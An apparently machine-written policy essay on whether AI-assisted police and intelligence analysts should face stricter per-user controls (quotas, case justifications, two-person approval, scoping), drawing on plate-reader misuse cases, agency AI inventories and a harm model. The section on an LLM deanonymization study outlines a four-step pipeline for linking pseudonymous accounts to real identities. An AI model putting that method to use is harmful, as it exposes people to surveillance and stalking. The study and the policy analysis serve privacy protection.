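# Whether AI-assisted analysts should face stricter per-user controls than human analysts

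## Analysts, databases and what AI assistance changes

Police forces, intelligence services and other government bodies keep large numbers of records about individuals, and their staff search them every day. An analyst here means any official, officer or contractor who searches government-held or government-bought records as part of the job, such as a detective looking up a number plate or an intelligence officer reading intercepted messages. Most searches are for real cases, but analysts make some out of curiosity or jealousy, or for private business.

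An AI-assisted analyst uses an AI system to choose, run, join or summarise searches of personal records, and can get through far more searches in a day than a colleague who types each one by hand. This raises the question of whether the assisted analyst should face stricter per-user controls than the colleague. A per-user control is a limit, record or approval tied to one identified user rather than to the whole agency. Hardly anyone has tested such controls on AI-assisted analysts. Most of the evidence comes from older rules for bulk and sensitive searches that did not involve AI, so it applies only by analogy.

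### What analysts search, and what a search leaves behind

A police department's own records management system holds incident and arrest reports, and its computer-aided dispatch system holds the history of emergency calls. Police can also search shared networks such as the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System, which officers across the state use to look up people and vehicles. Licence plate readers add records of where vehicles have been. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* explains that Flock Safety, one of the largest American suppliers, runs roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and store the images and plates in databases that police can search.

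Intelligence agencies also hold calls, emails and messages that they have intercepted under a legal power, which analysts search by name, telephone number or address. The government buys other data, such as commercial identity files that list a person's past addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Some systems combine several sources. In a list of immigration-enforcement contracts, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine describes the case management system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as having access to information from across the federal government. The same document cites a request for information on "Big Data & Ad Tech" that ICE's parent department issued in January 2026.

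Database searches work in much the same way everywhere. The analyst logs in to an account that determines which records she can access. She enters a term, such as a name or a plate, and often a reason. A query is one search of a database with a given term. The system returns any matches and adds a line to its audit log, a lasting record of who searched for what, when and for what stated reason. According to 404 Media's *Police told to be as vague as permissible*, the Flock logs that police departments have released include the searching agency, the officer's name and the time of each search.

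Access logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Police Magazine notes that Flock has always kept a record of every plate search, but that auditing those records has been "manual, tedious, and reactive". In San Jose, an off-duty police officer used Flock data on his personal phone to track down a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence. The department fired him, barred such access from personal devices and promised monthly audits. KTVU's *SJPD officer fired after using Flock cameras to help cousin* reports that officials conceded a monthly audit does not prevent abuse in real time.

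### One request, by hand and by an AI agent

In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a witness to a burglary notes the plate of a car leaving the scene, and a detective wants to know who drives it and whether that person has turned up in similar cases.

Working by hand, she first enters the plate in the state vehicle system, which returns the registered owner's name, date of birth and address. She then searches for the name in her department's records system, the address in the dispatch history, the plate in the camera network, and perhaps the name again in a commercial identity database. Each search is a separate query, often behind a separate login, and should leave its own line in a log. A man of the same name in a 2019 burglary report may be the owner, his father or a stranger, so she compares birth dates and addresses and discards the records that do not match. Finally, she writes the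 summary. Even if it is only one page, it is a dossier, a file that joins records about one person from several sources.

*Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025) similarly describes a detective's morning spent running several searches in Flock, pulling data from the dispatch and records systems, comparing spreadsheets and chasing possible matches one at a time. Garrett Langley is Flock's chief executive and was announcing a product meant to remove that work, so he had a commercial interest in making it sound tedious, but the sequence of steps is plausible enough.

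An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing and running its own searches or other actions. The detective types her request as a sentence. The agent looks up the owner and queries the other sources, using the results of one search to choose the next. If it finds a second car at the same address, it searches that car's plate, and if an old report names a co-defendant, it searches for the co-defendant. It then joins the records that appear to concern the same person and drafts the summary. A batch query also runs many queries from a single user action, but the user draws up the list of search terms beforehand.

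The detective still chooses to ask, judges the answer and acts on it. Langley calls this "middle-to-middle" automation, in which the software gathers and sorts while people keep the beginning and the end. But the middle contains many small decisions. Working by hand, the detective has to consider whether the co-defendant is worth a search and whether two records with the same name refer to the same man, and she can stop at any of these points. The work also takes her hours, which limits how many people she can look into. The agent removes that limit, though how much this should matter is a separate question. One sentence from her can set off five queries or fifty, and she may see none of the intermediate choices unless the product displays them.

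Much therefore depends on her review of the finished product, and there is some reason to doubt that review. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) recounts a closed meeting of police leaders in April 2026, where one participant described tools whose outputs staff had accepted without scrutiny because nobody had built the habit of checking. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but it fits a concern raised by Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University. He told Stateline he worried that an AI system would offer a likely suspect first, and police and prosecutors would have to work backwards to find out whether the answer was right.

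Flock's own product shows how much AI can change the first step, finding the person. In August 2026 WIRED published an investigation of OS Investigate, formerly Nightshift, a tool its reporters had reconstructed from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises the findings. The tool can connect vehicle sightings with case files, arrest records, dispatch logs and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts that WIRED examined, 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. One prompt tells the tool to find everybody arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and prepare a detailed "workup" on three of them. That single instruction produces three dossiers, in the sense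 used above, on people the officer need not have had in mind beforehand.

Flock told WIRED that the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before any wider release. It did not dispute the features. WIRED's reporters could see the prompts and search forms but not the checks on Flock's servers, so the exposed files do not show what the tool would refuse to do.

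### Ordinary misuse, and four controls

Database abuse does not require AI assistance. In April 2026, prosecutors announced that Robert Jay Josett, a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, had pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours: unauthorised computer access and fraud, annoying and repeated phone calls, and contempt of court for violating a restraining order. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Former O.C. cop used database to track woman* (2026), follows the district attorney's news release. Between June and December 2023, Josett made 13 inquiries in the state's law enforcement system about people and vehicles unrelated to his job, including his wife and a woman with whom he was having an affair. The department put him on leave that December. Prosecutors say he still got into its plate-reader system in June 2024 and used it to track the woman's new boyfriend.

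The court ordered a 52-week domestic violence programme and three years of probation, which the Los Angeles Times describes as informal and CBS News' *Ex-Costa Mesa police officer accused of using FLOCK cameras* describes as formal. The reports also differ on which system was searched. The Los Angeles Times' follow-up, *Costa Mesa to audit license plate reader program after misuse* (2026), attributes the 13 searches to Flock, while the newspaper's earlier story and CBS News both place the 2023 lookups in the state system.

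The method required only a working login and a few names. If the prosecutors' account of June 2024 is right, the login still worked six months after the department had sent Josett home. In March 2026, long after the department had dismissed Josett, a Costa Mesa councilmember cited a police statement that the department regularly audited access to Flock data and that no unauthorised use had been reported. Either the audits had missed the plate-reader search or the statement left it out, and councillors could not tell which. After the plea, several of them joined residents in asking for a deeper audit.

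The available counts of plate-reader misuse by police come from journalists and campaigners. The Next Web reports that The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officials who had been accused or charged over such misuse, with Flock cameras involved in 46 of the cases. USA Today's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison* counts at least 27 police and sheriff's employees whom agencies have arrested, fired, suspended or investigated as a result of the newspaper's own reporting. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a running list of reported cases from the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group, includes three Indianapolis officers for September 2026 alone.

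No auditor or inspectorate produced these figures. The lists probably overlap, and they count only people who were caught, so they give a minimum number of offenders but no rate. To estimate a rate, an auditor would have to check a random sample of logged searches against case files.

The scale of misuse varies widely across the newspaper cases. Zachary Klein, a police officer in Lufkin, Texas, ran more than 25,000 improper Flock searches from July 2024 onwards, according to the district attorney who prosecuted him. Over two years, that is about 34 a day. He pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts and was sentenced to five years in prison on 30 September 2026. The case as reported did not involve an AI agent.

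Four per-user controls are the main candidates for dealing with conduct like this:

- A quota caps how much one user may search in a given period.
- A case justification is a recorded reason, tied to an open case, that the user must give for a search.
- Two-person approval means that a second authorised person must agree before an action goes ahead, such as the compiling of a dossier.
- Scoping restricts which records, fields and operations a user or an AI agent can reach for a given task.

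A quota might have stopped Klein within weeks, but almost any quota loose enough for a detective's work would also have allowed Josett's 13 inquiries.

### What agencies were running in 2026

The best public evidence on how American federal agencies use AI comes from the inventories they must publish. The Department of Homeland Security reported more than 200 active uses in the inventory it posted early in 2026, nearly 37 per cent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE accounted for 25 of the additions. In one of them, the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a large language model summarises each tip the public submits online and recommends a case category. Analysts see the short summary before they read the details. The tool, from the data-analysis company Palantir, has been in use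 since May 2025.

A second Palantir product, ELITE, gives deportation officers addresses extracted from rap sheets and warrants. The Department of Homeland Security presumed it to be "high-impact", a label that brings extra risk management, then decided that it was not, reasoning that its outputs are limited to cleaned-up address data and are not a principal basis for decisions. That reasoning fits poorly with the department's own entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, where it promises officers "higher-quality leads".

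The Department of Justice's 2025 AI inventory has 315 entries. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that only four are agentic, up from none the year before. One of the four estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. The office that supports federal prosecutors uses a Palantir tool to integrate and analyse case information. The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50, and Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* finds them concentrated in translation, transcription, summarising, triage and identity matching. These tools mostly do one job each, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that an FBI analyst might use as many as seven AI systems on a single criminal case. The inventory counts kinds of use, however, so its entries don't show how many people use each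 tool.

Local police publish less, and vendors supply some of the missing information. Mark43, which sells records software to more than 300 public safety agencies, offers BriefAI, which summarises case information for investigators and supervisors. The company told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, that agencies choose who can use them, and that the system keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that Longeye, a start-up, was working with 12 agencies to test software that lets detectives search hours of jail calls, interviews and police footage. Search data reported in 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* show that officers have also used Flock's plain-language search at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars, with descriptions such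 as "person on skateboard".

Sources differ on how far police already use AI agents. TRULEO, another vendor, says in a press release that hundreds of American agencies use its AI agent platform, which can gather intelligence across databases and write case briefs. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles Police Department's chief information officer told the city's police commission that the department's AI systems are "non-agentic", meaning they cannot make decisions or carry out tasks autonomously. Police1's trade article *Turning data into decisions* says that no single agency has put the whole chain from raw evidence to finished analysis into practice, though pilots cover parts of it. Police use tools that search and summarise every day, but the evidence that agents already run whole inquiries for many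 forces is mostly advertising.

The survey evidence is inconclusive. The National Policing Institute reports that 83 per cent of agencies at its April 2026 meeting had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and that 44 per cent had trained nobody to use AI. Microsoft paid for the meeting, which was invitation-only and mostly West Coast. Thirteen agencies attended, but no whole number out of thirteen gives 83 per cent (15 out of 18 does), so the percentages may count individual respondents. In Britain, the government-backed centre PoliceAI opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for the 43 forces of England and Wales.

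Official lists also miss any AI that staff use on their own. One participant at the same April meeting warned colleagues that officers and deputies were already using AI, perhaps outside policy and without "anybody's approval". The institute says in its brief that some do so on personal devices or accounts, which a department's audit log does not cover.

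## What counts as AI-assisted, and stricter than what

In the question of whether AI-assisted analysts should face stricter controls, both "AI-assisted" and "stricter" are unclear. People who agree on every fact about a control can still disagree about whether it is stricter, because they compare it with different baselines.

### Five cases at the edge of "AI-assisted"

An analyst counts as AI-assisted here if an AI system chooses, runs, joins or summarises her searches. Lawmakers have defined AI differently for other purposes.

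Suppose a detective writes a report herself and asks a language model to tidy the prose. The model runs no searches, so she is not AI-assisted in the sense that matters for database access. California law still covers something close to this. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires police agencies to adopt a policy that any official report generated with AI, "either fully or partially", must disclose that AI was used and name the program. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill mentions systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative enhanced by generative AI. The software must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used AI to create the report, according to *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW. This is reasonable for a statute about who wrote a document that may become evidence.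 It would work badly as a trigger for search controls, because it could apply to an officer who had AI rework one paragraph and miss a colleague who ran AI searches all morning and wrote up the results herself.

Other rules exclude polishing. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to American federal agencies, excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system can avoid that label if it only refines work a person has already completed and does not materially change the result.

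Summarising is harder to classify. Suppose the detective runs 12 searches herself, then has a model condense the results to a page. Police1 describes investigative AI largely as a tool for analysing reports, interviews and surveillance logs that police have already collected. A model that can see only the records the detective has already opened does not widen her access, but it leaves her more time to search for other people, and its summary may amount to a dossier. The definition therefore includes her.

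European law treats this kind of work leniently. One of the European Commission's law enforcement examples is a system that collects and pre-sorts prior convictions, probation reports and other records into a case file for human officers. The Commission counts this as preparation for a risk assessment, which qualifies for an exemption. Another example is a system that suggests suspects when a child goes missing by analysing the movements and past offences of people on a sex offenders' register. The Commission treats that system as high-risk because it profiles individuals. Under the draft guidelines, the test is how close the tool's task is to the final human decision. The American memo's "high-impact" label similarly depends on whether AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision. Both tests help protect people from bad decisions, but neither depends on how many people's records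 the tool opened, and an analyst who snoops on a neighbour may never make an official decision.

With plain-language search, the analyst types a sentence and a model converts it into a query. The model helped choose the search, so she is AI-assisted. How much the model adds depends on the sentence. "Red pickups on Main Street on Tuesday night" may produce the same filter she could have built from drop-down menus. A request for everyone who fits a pattern of behaviour, like some of the prompts in Flock's OS Investigate, goes well beyond such a filter.

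The awkward case is a batch query in which an analyst uses a conventional script to look up 1,000 number plates in turn and save the results. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that follows fixed human-programmed rules, such as a database system that filters records by set criteria, is not AI. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines also exclude "manually programmed scripts". The American memo likewise excludes robotic process automation and other systems that only follow human-defined rules. The analyst is therefore not AI-assisted, even though he has run 1,000 queries. The detective's plain-language search may have run only one, and the model that summarised her earlier results ran none.

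The line between a script and AI is also less clear than these definitions suggest. The Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Act covers the method when it is used in decisions about people, such as who is eligible for public benefits. A script that used logistic regression to rank its 1,000 plates by suspicion would be subject to that dispute. An analyst who asks a chatbot to write the script and then runs it himself is also hard to classify, because AI wrote the code but makes no choices while it runs.

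Any sensible definition of AI-assisted includes an agent that chooses its own searches. But vendors can build such an agent from parts that look harmless separately, such as a search tool, a record matcher and a summariser. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats linked components as a single system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and applies this principle to agentic systems. Search controls could likewise count everything that follows from one instruction as the work of one agent. The draft is non-binding, and it gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the relevant high-risk rules.

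| Case | AI-assisted? | Queries run by the software after one user action |
|---|---|---|
| AI polishes a finished report | No | None |
| AI summarises records already retrieved | Yes | None |
| Plain-language search | Yes | Often one |
| Conventional script with 1,000 plates | No | 1,000 |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | Yes | As many as the agent chooses, up to any limit set |

A rule that applies only to AI-assisted analysts would therefore cover the summariser but not the script, which is a problem for anyone deciding what should trigger a rule.

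### Three baselines for "stricter"

Two imaginary analysts help show what "stricter" means. Each handles three cases a day, and searching for one person takes one query. The manual analyst searches for 30 people a day, while the assisted analyst uses an agent and searches for 3,000. These numbers are invented, as are those in the rest of this section except where a real case is named.

One baseline is to apply the same rule to every query. If the agency requires a written reason for every search, whether a person or an AI runs it, neither analyst faces a stricter control by this measure.

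Another baseline is the same burden per case. If a reason takes 20 seconds to type, the manual analyst spends 10 minutes a day on reasons, or a little over three minutes per case. The assisted analyst would need 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, or more than five and a half hours per case, so the same rule would make her job impossible. The agency could equalise the burden by asking both analysts for one reason per case, but a single reason would then cover 10 searches by the manual analyst and 1,000 by the assisted analyst, giving her the looser rule per query.

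The last baseline is equal expected harm per user. The agency adjusts its controls until misuse by assisted analysts is expected to cause no more damage per person than misuse by manual analysts. The two groups may face different rules and burdens.

A daily cap of 50 people shows how far these measures can diverge. The cap is formally equal because it applies to everyone. The manual analyst, who searches for only 30 people a day, is unaffected, but the assisted analyst loses 2,950 of her 3,000 searches, or more than 98 per cent. She can fairly complain that the cap burdens only her, and her agency can fairly reply that she may still search for more people than her colleague does.

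### A simple model of expected harm

To compare harm per user, it helps to break misuse into factors that a control might change:

**Expected harm = number of misusers × people each reaches per day × days until detection × harm per person**

A hypothetical agency has two groups of 1,000 analysts, one working manually and one with AI assistance. Each group contains two misusers, who search only for improper targets and look up new people every day. The agency catches each misuser after 30 working days. Every person they search for suffers one unit of harm.

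| Group | Misusers | People reached per day | Days until detection | Total harm | Harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| Assisted, no cap | 2 | 3,000 | 30 | 180,000 | 180 |
| Assisted, cap of 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 3,000 | 3 |

Even if the manual group and the uncapped assisted group follow the same rule for each query, with the same proportion of dishonest staff and the same delay before anyone notices misuse, the expected harm per user differs by a factor of 100. To close that gap through faster detection alone, the agency would have to catch assisted misusers within three-tenths of a working day. Because the factors multiply, it could instead combine a cap of 300 people a day with detection within three days, which would also bring the total back to 1,800.

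Nobody knows the real values, because the published cases of misuse don't establish a rate. The model can show the direction of a control's effect and roughly how strong the control must be, but it cannot forecast how much harm an agency will suffer.

The number of people reached depends on what the misuser wants as well as on what the tool allows. Zachary Klein's improper Flock searches averaged about 34 a day, so the manual figure of 30 is within the range of real conduct. Robert Josett made 13 inquiries in about half a year. An agent able to search for 3,000 people a day would have been of little extra use to him, because he was interested in only a handful. It might have done more damage by assembling a fuller picture of each person, which would count in the model as greater harm per person. Whether the extra reach justifies extra rules depends partly on how many misusers resemble Klein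 and how many resemble Josett.

Each of the four controls works mainly on one or two of the factors. A quota lowers the number of people a misuser can reach in a day. A case justification should lower the number of misusers, since some people will hesitate to attach a false reason to a real case. It may also shorten the time until detection by giving an auditor something to check against the case file. Two-person approval is also meant to lower the number of misusers who succeed, because a dishonest analyst needs either an accomplice or a careless approver. Scoping lowers the harm per person by withholding sensitive fields, such as a home address, from tasks that don't need them, and it can lower the number of people reached by closing off whole sets of records.

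These effects are not independent, although the multiplication treats them that way. A manual analyst who suddenly ran 3,000 searches in a day would stand out in an audit log, so large-scale misuse might be noticed sooner. The same number would look normal in an office where agents run that many every day.

The model also leaves out honest error. If one search in 1,000 attaches a stranger's record to the wrong person, the manual analyst makes that mistake about once every 33 working days and the assisted analyst makes it three times a day. Neither analyst is misusing the searches, so their mistakes add no harm in the model, even if police question the stranger.

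Chilling effects are missing too. People who know that the police can easily look them up may stay away from a protest or choose not to report a crime, even if no analyst searches for them. This harm comes from the ability to search, so catching every rogue employee would not remove it.

Finally, the model depends on the agency wanting to stop the misuse. If a police chief orders dossiers on local critics, the analysts who compile them are following orders. The chief can raise the quota, open a case to supply the justification, appoint a compliant second approver and widen the permissions. "Days until detection" then matters little inside the agency, because the chief who gave the order is also the person who should act on the audit log.

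## Whether AI assistance justifies stricter controls

The argument for stricter controls on AI-assisted analysts has four premises:

1. The labour of searching used to limit how much one analyst could misuse records.
2. AI removes much of that labour.
3. The detection of misuse does not speed up to match.
4. Controls should track what one person can do.

If all four are true, an AI-assisted analyst can do more harm before anyone stops her than an unassisted colleague under the same rules, and her agency should tighten her controls until the expected harm per user is equal again. The argument covers abuse of access by employees for their own purposes, not abuse that their superiors order.

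The evidence applies to AI-assisted analysts only by analogy, because it comes mainly from essays on privacy and the cost of surveillance, a German court judgment about police software bought in 2017, and an experiment on public web pages.

### Labour as an unwritten limit

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which is the US Constitution's limit on government searches. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

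Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, quantified that observation. They estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and assumed that covertly tailing a car through a city takes five cars with one agent in each. Running each car adds $5 an hour, for a total of $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days around the clock. Installing and removing a GPS tracker takes two agents two hours in total, and the tracking service costs about $40 a month.

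| Method | Cost of tracking one person for 28 days |
|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, with two agents following in a car | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 |

From these figures they derived a rule of thumb for courts that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The beeper doesn't trigger the rule, because it saves only about 60 per cent. The GPS tracker does, because it costs 1/770 as much as the five cars. Bankston and Soltani concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they confine the proposal to location tracking, though they hope it will be useful elsewhere.

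Surden (2007) argues more generally, in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, that society often relies on physical or technical difficulty to prevent conduct it would otherwise have to ban. One of his examples is the paper court file. A single case can produce thousands of documents, some containing social security numbers or financial details. Anyone could read them, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and going through the pages by hand, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Putting searchable files online removed that protection, much as repealing a privacy law would have, but without a vote by any legislature.

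Surden also argues that a physical barrier stops conduct outright, while a law only deters it, to a degree that depends on the chances of detection and punishment and the size of the penalty. A written ban on snooping is therefore a weaker substitute for the old drudgery of searching than a cap enforced by software. But that drudgery was a crude barrier that blocked useful searches along with improper ones, and its replacement can be narrower. Surden leaves policymakers to decide whether a particular interest deserves a replacement barrier.

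Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, offers a theory of how courts respond to new technology in constitutional law. As Kerr restates it in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, judges tighten the rules when change greatly expands government power and loosen them when change restricts it, to restore the earlier level of power. Bankston and Soltani built on this theory, and their rule of thumb attempts to measure when an adjustment is due. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied that the theory does not easily explain many of the Supreme Court's cases or help with the hardest current ones. Kerr has since become more confident in the theory. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him as calling equilibrium-adjustment the Court's "adopted methodology", based on its decisions in *Riley* and *Carpenter*,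 two cases about mobile phone data.

Kerr's theory, even if right, concerns the balance between the state and the public. A court can restore that balance by requiring a warrant, without changing how an agency supervises its staff. The loss of the old labour justifies per-user controls only if that labour limited what an individual employee could do, as well as what the agency could afford.

The labour that older methods required did deter misuse to some extent. A covert tail takes five people, so an officer who wanted to follow his former wife for a month would have had to recruit four colleagues, any of whom might have reported him. With a plate-reader login, he can track her alone. The $184,800 in wages would not have deterred him directly, because he would not have been the one paying it. The need for colleagues worked a little like two-person approval, although nobody designed it that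 way.

One objection to the premise that labour limited misuse is that much of the documented misuse consists of a few lookups, like Robert Josett's 13 in the Costa Mesa case. Stateline lists similar allegations of tracking people for personal reasons in eight other states. Thirteen searches take less than an hour, so the premise fails for misuse of this kind.

The objection is weaker when applied to dossiers. Looking up a plate is quick, but it takes hours of reading to work out from the results where a man works, who lives with him and when he is usually away. That labour may well have limited how much a jealous officer learned about the one person he cared about. We can't tell from newspaper cases how often it did, because the reports mostly cover the searches and include little about what the officer did with the results.

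### What AI removes

GPS made location data cheap to collect, but someone still had to review it. Bankston and Soltani's figures exclude the cost of that review, which AI reduces.

Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argued in written testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that many protections had relied on the high cost of surveillance and that AI could remove those protections. He gave the example of a language model that infers a person's link to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and the location of the person's phone during services. An analyst could combine these three sources by hand to make the same inference, but not for a whole city.

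The example is hypothetical, and EFF campaigns against mass surveillance. Guariglia asked Congress to ban the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. He also asked it to reform Section 702, a law under which American agencies collect foreigners' communications and sweep up some Americans' messages. Both measures would bind whole agencies. Someone can accept everything he said about the falling cost of surveillance and still see no need for extra controls on individual analysts.

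*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on cost. It describes an experiment on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose real names were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts into a profile and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person.

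The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67 per cent). It gave 25 wrong names and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases, so about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to conceal their identity.

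A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves and cannot be sure of them.

Another test is closer to an analyst's work, because it matched records between two fixed collections without searching the open web. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system worked in four steps:

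- A language model extracted identifying details from each person's text.
- A similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates.
- Language models chose the likeliest candidate, or none, and checked the choice.
- The system kept only matches above a chosen level of confidence.

The system linked 45.1 per cent of the profiles when its threshold was set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, linked 0.1 per cent at the same accuracy. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise; the difference is that the models cost less.

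The size of the saving is harder to estimate. The paper states that the agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but it reports no test in which people attempted the same task. A rough calculation suggests that the agent would meet Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test even if the work took a person much less time than that. At their rate of $50 an hour, a person's work costs ten times as much as the cheapest run after 12 minutes, and ten times as much as the most expensive run after 48 minutes. The agent meets the test if an identification takes a person longer than that. The calculation mixes 2014 wages with 2026 computing costs and leaves out the time someone should spend checking the agent's answer. Checking matters because one name in ten is wrong and the police may visit the person named.

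Government records also differ from web posts. A police file usually has a name on it, so an analyst seldom needs to unmask a pseudonym. More often, she needs to decide whether a witness statement and an arrest report refer to the same man. The experiment suggests that language models can do this kind of matching cheaply, but it did not include police records, where a shared surname or an old address could mislead them.

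A common objection is that mass searching predates AI. A conventional script can look up 1,000 plates at once, the FBI made millions of searches for Americans' communications in 2021, and Zachary Klein made more than 25,000 improper plate searches with no reported use of an AI agent. The objection is right about looking up names or plates from a ready-made list, because batch queries had already removed the labour that AI is supposed to remove.

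Bankston and Soltani compare each surveillance technique with the generation just before it. They place GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, so they measure both against older methods such as the beeper and conclude that both call for legal protection, whether or not one is much cheaper than the other. By the same logic, an AI agent that works through a list of plates belongs with the script that did so last year. Both are far cheaper than typing in each plate by hand, so any case for limits covers the script as much as the agent, and AI adds little to it. AI adds more to the case where the agent reads free text and decides which records belong together, because the earlier generation for that work is either a person or a statistical method that found almost nobody in the 89,000-account test. It also adds more where the agent decides whom to search for next, since a script needs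 that list beforehand.

Agencies are still trying out many of these tools, which affects how soon rules for them should be settled. Kerr argues that judicial delay is an important precondition for successful adjustment, which is a reason for courts to be slow to announce constitutional rules on AI agents. It is a much weaker reason for a police department to wait, since the department can change a software setting again next month.

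### Whether detection keeps pace

The greater reach that AI gives analysts would do no extra harm if agencies caught assisted misusers proportionately sooner. But an audit that samples the log is likely to catch them later when the misuse is small in scale.

Suppose an analyst makes 13 improper searches over 130 working days, roughly the Costa Mesa pattern, and otherwise does honest work. Her log would have 3,900 entries if she searched for 30 people a day manually, and 390,000 if she used an agent to search for 3,000 a day. An auditor who checks 100 random entries and recognises every improper search among them would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one in the manual log, but only about 0.3 per cent in the assisted log. The auditor would have to check about 10,000 entries in the assisted log to have the same chance as in the manual log.

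These numbers are invented, and they assume that the auditor recognises every false reason, which would not happen in practice. They also assume that the misuser has plenty of legitimate searches to hide among. Somebody who looked up strangers all day would appear in even a small sample of either log. But the example shows why an organisation that keeps the same audit routine after buying an AI tool can detect less misuse.

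Makers of police software argue that AI makes oversight easier. Stateline reports that Flock has said misuse of its system is rare and that permanent audit logs help to identify and investigate it. Zach Barden, who leads AI products at the records company Mark43, told Stateline that AI "should increase accountability, not reduce it". Both companies sell these products, and neither supports its claim with a measurement of how quickly anyone catches misuse.

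There is still a good argument behind the sales talk, which is that AI assistance can leave a fuller record of an analyst's work. When a detective searches by hand, the log may show a name, a time and a short reason, but not why she opened one file and skipped another, or what she wrote on a notepad afterwards. Software that runs an agent can record the analyst's instruction in her own words, every query that followed, the records the agent opened and the summary it wrote. An instruction such as "find out who my ex is seeing" is far better evidence of misuse than a plate number alone.

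Such a log also gives the auditor less to review if it groups all the queries under the instruction that caused them, because she can then compare each instruction with the case file. An analyst who handles three cases a day might give 20 or 30 instructions, however many people the agent searches for. The auditor then draws her sample of 100 from a few thousand instructions, as she did from a few thousand manual searches, and the chance of detection rises again. An agency could have another program read every instruction and flag the unusual ones, though it would then have to find out how often that program misses something.

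If the agency keeps the full record, groups it by instruction and has someone review it, the logging objection defeats the premise that detection fails to keep pace. However, any of these steps can fail. The officers who misused ordinary plate readers also left logs, but in some cases months passed before anyone acted. Guariglia warns that lack of time, procedure or interest stops people from verifying what AI systems produce, and the same problems affect people who check how their colleagues used those systems.

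A careful misuser can also word his requests to hide his purpose. He can ask for a summary of one person's reports under one open case and a comparison of two addresses under another. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about AI companies blocking attempts to unmask people, because their own method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own. An agency has an advantage over an AI company because it can see the case file and the user's other requests, but it loses that advantage if staff move to unapproved tools, which leave nothing in the agency's log.

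### Whether controls should follow reach

Even if the other premises hold, it may seem unfair to treat two analysts differently because of the software they use. An officer who looks up a neighbour out of jealousy wrongs the neighbour in the same way whether he types the name himself or asks an AI agent to do it.

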